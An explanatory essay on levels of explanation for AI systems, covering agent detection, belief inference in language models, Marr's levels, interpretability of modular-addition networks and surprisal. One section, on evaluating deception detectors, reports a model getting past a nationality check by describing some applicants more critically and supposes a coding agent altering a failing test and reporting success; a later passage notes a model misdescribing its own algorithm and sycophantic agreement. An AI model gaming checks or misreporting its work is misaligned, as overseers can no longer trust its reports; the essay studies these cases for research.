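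Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) calculates what each level adds to a system's causal workings, instead of looking for a single best level as the earlier theory did. It counts a system as more complex if these contributions are spread over many levels. This fits the way scientists use several levels at once. But the calculation still has to average over possible causes, so the choice of weights remains a concern. A high score for a coarse level also doesn't mean that the level predicts anything a complete fine model would miss. Effective information is better read as a measure of how reliable and specific a description's causal claims are.

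### Agent or device?

The intentional stance can also be stated as a statistical hypothesis. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses whatever best serves some goal. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour.

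Suppose we watch an unfamiliar robot choose among three exits at each of ten junctions. If it turns at random, the probability of the turns we see is 1 in 3¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. If it follows a stored list of turns, the probability is the same, because only one of the 59,000 possible lists matches what we see and we have no reason to favour that one in advance. Now suppose it is an agent heading for one of 60 junctions, and it takes the best exit 90 per cent of the time. If all ten turns were the best ones for reaching junction 41, their probability is at least 0.9¹⁰/60, or about 1 in 170. Starting from equal odds, the agent hypothesis is now at least 340 times as likely as either of the others. It does better because naming a destination is shorter than listing the turns, which is also why Dennett's patterns count as real.

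The answer depends on which devices and goals we consider. Any device is a perfect agent if its goal can be "do exactly what this device does", so Orseau, McGill and Legg's method must give contrived goals a low prior probability. They tested it only on movements in a toy grid.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, quantifies the comparison by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. If the robot takes the best exit 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks either of the others equally often, knowing its goal improves prediction by about 1 bit per choice. The maximum improvement with three exits is 1.58 bits, and for a robot that turns at random the improvement is zero.

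From past behaviour alone, neither method can distinguish an agent from a device programmed with the best route. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, suggests testing this by intervention, because an agent would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. If we swap two aisles and the robot can learn about the change, it will take a new route if it is an agent, but make the same turns as before if it is following a stored list.

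### Do language models act on beliefs?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number, inferred from some of a language model's answers, predicts the model's other answers. The study used nine models and three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each kind had 500 cases. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision.

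Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a model might have to:

- recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent;
- decide on screening when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless test;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

A model that thinks the probability is 15 per cent should say no to all three.

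Smolin and Wilder give each case a latent variable *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The probability of choosing action *j* is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Because β is positive, a stronger belief can only make the action more likely. Without some restriction like this, one number with enough digits could encode any behaviour, as in the maps that Sutter and colleagues studied. After fitting the equations, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse.

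For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Neither a second latent number nor more flexible curves noticeably improved them. The most capable models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder tested on a kind of question and a wording they had left out of the fitting, which is good evidence of a projectable pattern.

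Asking for a probability directly also worked well. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same risk when it was worded differently.

A belief may belong to a particular conversation as much as to a model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

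### Why deception is harder to identify

The models in these experiments were told what to aim for, so the main unknown was what they believed. Researchers who study deception usually know neither a model's goals nor its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) also takes the intentional stance, and points out that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps us infer the third. We can often guess that an animal wants food or safety, but it is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything.

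To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues found that apparent examples often have other explanations:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the role of a guard, assured the president that a facility was secure although its instructions described an incident there. But it wrote the scene like fiction, with descriptions of its posture and voice, so it may not have been trying to mislead anyone.
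- Gemini, told that it was a different model called Qwen, kept saying so under ordinary questioning. The instruction may have changed its belief about itself, in which case it wasn't lying.
- Another group trained a model to summarise loan applications and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which got past the check. This could be a plan to deceive or a habit formed in training.

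Smolin and Wilder's results don't resolve such cases. If a model consistently answered as though a patient's risk were 10 per cent, their method would give 10 per cent as the model's belief, whether the answers were sincere or a pretence.

In conversation, a language model's only actions are its statements, so an observer who catches a contradiction may not know which statement reflects what it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools and write software could provide better evidence, because their actions may contradict their statements. But longer tasks also allow more explanations for the same behaviour. For example, a coding agent might alter a failing test and then report that its program works. To find out whether it meant to mislead, researchers would need to vary the situation, such as by changing whether anyone will read the report.

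## What do Marr's three levels explain about AI systems?

Two explanations of the same behaviour can both be right if they answer different questions. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information:

- Computational level: what does it compute, and why is that the right thing to compute?
- Algorithmic level: how does it represent its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other?
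- Implementational level: what physical parts carry out those steps?

Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. To explain why, he listed what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, and neither should paying for them in two separate piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr took these rules to define addition. (Strictly, a few odd operations also satisfy them, including one that charges nothing for two identical items, but no shop would want those.)

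A cash register's algorithm might be to write prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when necessary. Another register might use binary numbers. The digits are positions of toothed wheels in an old machine and voltages in a newer one.

### Questions, not sizes

All three of Marr's questions apply to parts of any size, so his levels don't run from transistors at the bottom to the whole machine at the top. For example, a circuit that adds two bits computes their sum and a carry, because larger adders need both. One group of gates outputs 1 if exactly one bit is 1, and another outputs 1 if both are. The gates are made of transistors.

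Marr's levels also differ from the warehouse robot's route map and simulator. A coarse-graining map links those two models, and a similar map can link an algorithm to its hardware. But the computational level also includes the reason for doing the computation, which no such map supplies. For example, no one could learn why a shop needs totals by examining the wheels of its cash register.

Marr considered the levels only loosely connected, since many algorithms compute the same function and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. But a choice at one level affects the others. For example, arithmetic is much harder with Roman numerals than with Arabic ones. Hardware can also change which function is computed. An eight-bit adder can't represent 300, so it turns 200 + 100 into 44 and a carry.

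*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Allen Newell and John Anderson wanted to refine Marr's levels by separating algorithms from the architecture that runs them. The architecture is the fixed machinery, including its memory size and basic operations. Anderson's description of the problem a mind has to solve also included its limited computing power, along with its goal and environment. Metareasoning, which means working out which computations are worth their time, similarly accounts for limited computing power, so it falls between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels.

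### Neuroscience on a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of brain research on a machine that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated the chip and recorded the state of 3,510 transistors while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

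In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. For 1,560 transistors, none of the games would start. For 186, exactly one game failed. These 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so the result doesn't show that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality tests whether one signal helps to predict another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, both of which store numbers, but for the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that compressed all the activity into six signals picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading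 and writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

None of this revealed how the chip is organised. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using registers and adders built from gates. Jonas and Kording call this missing organisation the "hierarchy of information processing" and don't assign it to one of Marr's levels. Most of it belongs to the algorithmic level, since they already had the full wiring and knew that the chip was running games.

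The chip only started games, so no experiment isolated a single operation. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would be more informative if the chip were repeating one calculation. They add that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. That is a reason to begin with what a system computes. Méloux and colleagues had this advantage when they tested their metrics on the same chip, because they started from an explanation that experts already accepted.

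### Predicting errors from the training task

Biologists have to infer what a brain evolved to do, but developers choose what a language model is trained to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this knowledge to predict errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. A system with that task should favour the most probable output for a given input, and by Bayes' rule

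$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}).$$

Even when only one output fits the input, a network's imperfect estimates leave some wrong outputs with a little probability. How common each output is in general can then affect the model's choice, though it shouldn't. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the letters favour "the cot" over "the cat" by nine to one. If "the cat" is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the model will prefer "the cat" by 20 to 9. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would make more errors when the answer or the task is rare, even if a simple procedure always gives the right answer. They place this analysis at Marr's computational level and don't claim that the models actually calculate how well an output fits the input or how common it is.

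One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common in tutorials, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. When the answers were ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences and 13 per cent of improbable strings of words. *Embers of Autoregression* can't fully explain why GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text searched for the paper. GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

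Shift ciphers make a good test because a shift's complexity is separate from its frequency online, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. In another test, GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent.

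These scores come from 2023 models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had also trained to reason before answering. On the original tests it did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones, though it did worse on the rare ones in some harder versions. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The theory correctly predicts that changing the training goal will change the errors, but it doesn't predict by how much.

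Models have improved a great deal since then, and one that can run code can decode any shift with a few lines of Python. But uneven preferences are still easy to find in small models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 which shift had produced a string of random letters. Each model favoured some shifts over others, even though the strings contained no evidence for any shift.

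### Two ways to add on a clock

Knowing the training task can help predict which answers a network gets wrong, but it doesn't explain how the network gets the others right. Modular addition shows why these are separate questions. It works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did such sums on a "clock" with 113 hours. It placed the numbers around circles and added their angles. With 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn and 60 degrees more, or 2 o'clock. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it relies on rules such as

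$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that use a different method. They called the first method the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two points. The midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2, as does every other pair whose midpoint is on the line from 1 to 7, except pairs whose midpoint is the centre. The network therefore only has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

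The exception is a pair of opposite numbers, such as 4 and 10. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross, so it doesn't identify the sum. A clock with an odd number of hours has no exact opposites. A network can also use several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, but they differ in confidence. A pizza network's confidence is lower when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles, while a clock network's confidence hardly depends on the distance between them.

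The architecture affects which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues found the clock method in an ordinary transformer and the pizza method in one with fixed attention. Attention normally lets a transformer vary the weight on each input, which gives it a way to multiply. Newell and Anderson's distinction between algorithm and architecture is useful here.

In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use the same algorithm may therefore depend on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

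### Circles in the activations

At the implementational level, we ask which numbers inside the network, called activations, represent the circles and which operations combine them. A coordinate on a circle may be spread over many activations.

A pizza network has to treat both ends of a line alike, so it needs to ignore the sign of a coordinate. Two standard units are enough:

$$|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x).$$

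For a coordinate of 0.5, the first unit outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. For −0.5, the outputs are swapped, so the sum is still 0.5.

Finding a circle doesn't prove that the network uses it, just as the transistors whose activity tracked a pixel's brightness didn't control that brightness. An interchange intervention can test whether the network uses the circle. If it does, replacing the circle coordinates for 5 with those for 6 while the network adds 9 and 5 should change the answer from 2 to 3.

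What counts as the implementation depends on the question. Activations implement the clock method, but they are also numbers in a program that runs on a chip. An engineer looking for a rounding error would treat the network's multiplications as the algorithm and the chip as the implementation.

### A programme borrowed from cognitive science

Ku and colleagues propose to study language models at all three levels with methods that psychologists and neuroscientists developed for minds and brains.

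| Level | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Compare answers with an ideal, such as the laws of probability | GPT-4's probabilities for related events were inconsistent in systematic ways |
| Algorithmic | Infer representations from errors and judgements of similarity | Models rated musical notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as people do |
| Implementational | Record internal activity, then change it | Researchers identified "induction heads", which help a model to learn from examples in its prompt |

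They also discuss problems with Marr's scheme. Neural networks blur the algorithmic and implementational levels, because no programmer wrote the algorithm separately from the network that runs it. In the pizza method, for example, dropping the sign of a coordinate is both a step in the algorithm and a consequence of the units available to the network.

Some researchers who use neural networks to model people raise another doubt. Ku and colleagues report that these researchers argue that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. The same could be true of language models, whose habits might be by-products of training that serve no purpose. An observer could still invent a purpose for them afterwards. *Embers of Autoregression* is less open to this objection because its predictions follow from the training task, and because it includes a case, sorting numbers, where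 the theory implies little difference.

### When a measurement brings in an algorithm

Some theories that researchers place at the computational level may not belong there. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about research on reading. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. According to surprisal theory, words with higher surprisal take more effort to read. Many researchers consider this a computational-level theory because the formula depends only on the word and its context, not on how the reader represents them. But they now usually get the probabilities from a language model.

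Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that choosing a particular model also means choosing an algorithm. They compared three small, older models: GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa. GPT-2 and Pythia gave similar final probabilities to the words that people had used to complete sentences, with a correlation of 0.92. They then worked out what each model would have predicted at every layer. In Pythia the probabilities of the words people had used rose gradually, while in GPT-2 they changed sharply at the last layer. Few of Pythia's top guesses in the earliest layers were actual words.

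These differences alone don't refute a computational-level theory. Clock and pizza networks also compute one function in different ways, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept that any computational-level theory allows this. They argue more convincingly that the theory should specify which probabilities matter and why. Choosing whichever model best fits the reading times doesn't do that. For example, the model may predict fragments of words, while people read whole words.

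A mistake in a popular dataset of reading times supports their concern. In 2025 its maintainers announced that the times in the original release were misaligned with the text by one word. Researchers had reported good fits to the misaligned data, so a good fit may not show that surprisal explains the effort of reading a particular word.

### Sorting explanations

Marr's three levels help us predict a system's behavior only once someone has answered a question at one of them. We can infer something about GPT-4's mistakes from the fact that it learned mainly by predicting text, but nothing from the fact that it can be studied at a computational level. Similarly, knowing that a network does modular addition isn't enough to predict how confident it will be about each sum, but knowing that it uses the pizza method helps.

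Marr's levels still help separate claims that are easy to confuse. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it added 36 and 59, it identified the function correctly but described the wrong algorithm.

Marr's levels are harder to apply to a system trained for several goals. A cash register has one job, which its designers can state. Developers train a chat model to predict text, and often to give answers that people rate highly and to solve problems. If the model agrees with a user's false claim, it may be imitating conversations in its training text, or it may have learned that raters like agreement. Comparing the model before and after its training on ratings would help separate these explanations.
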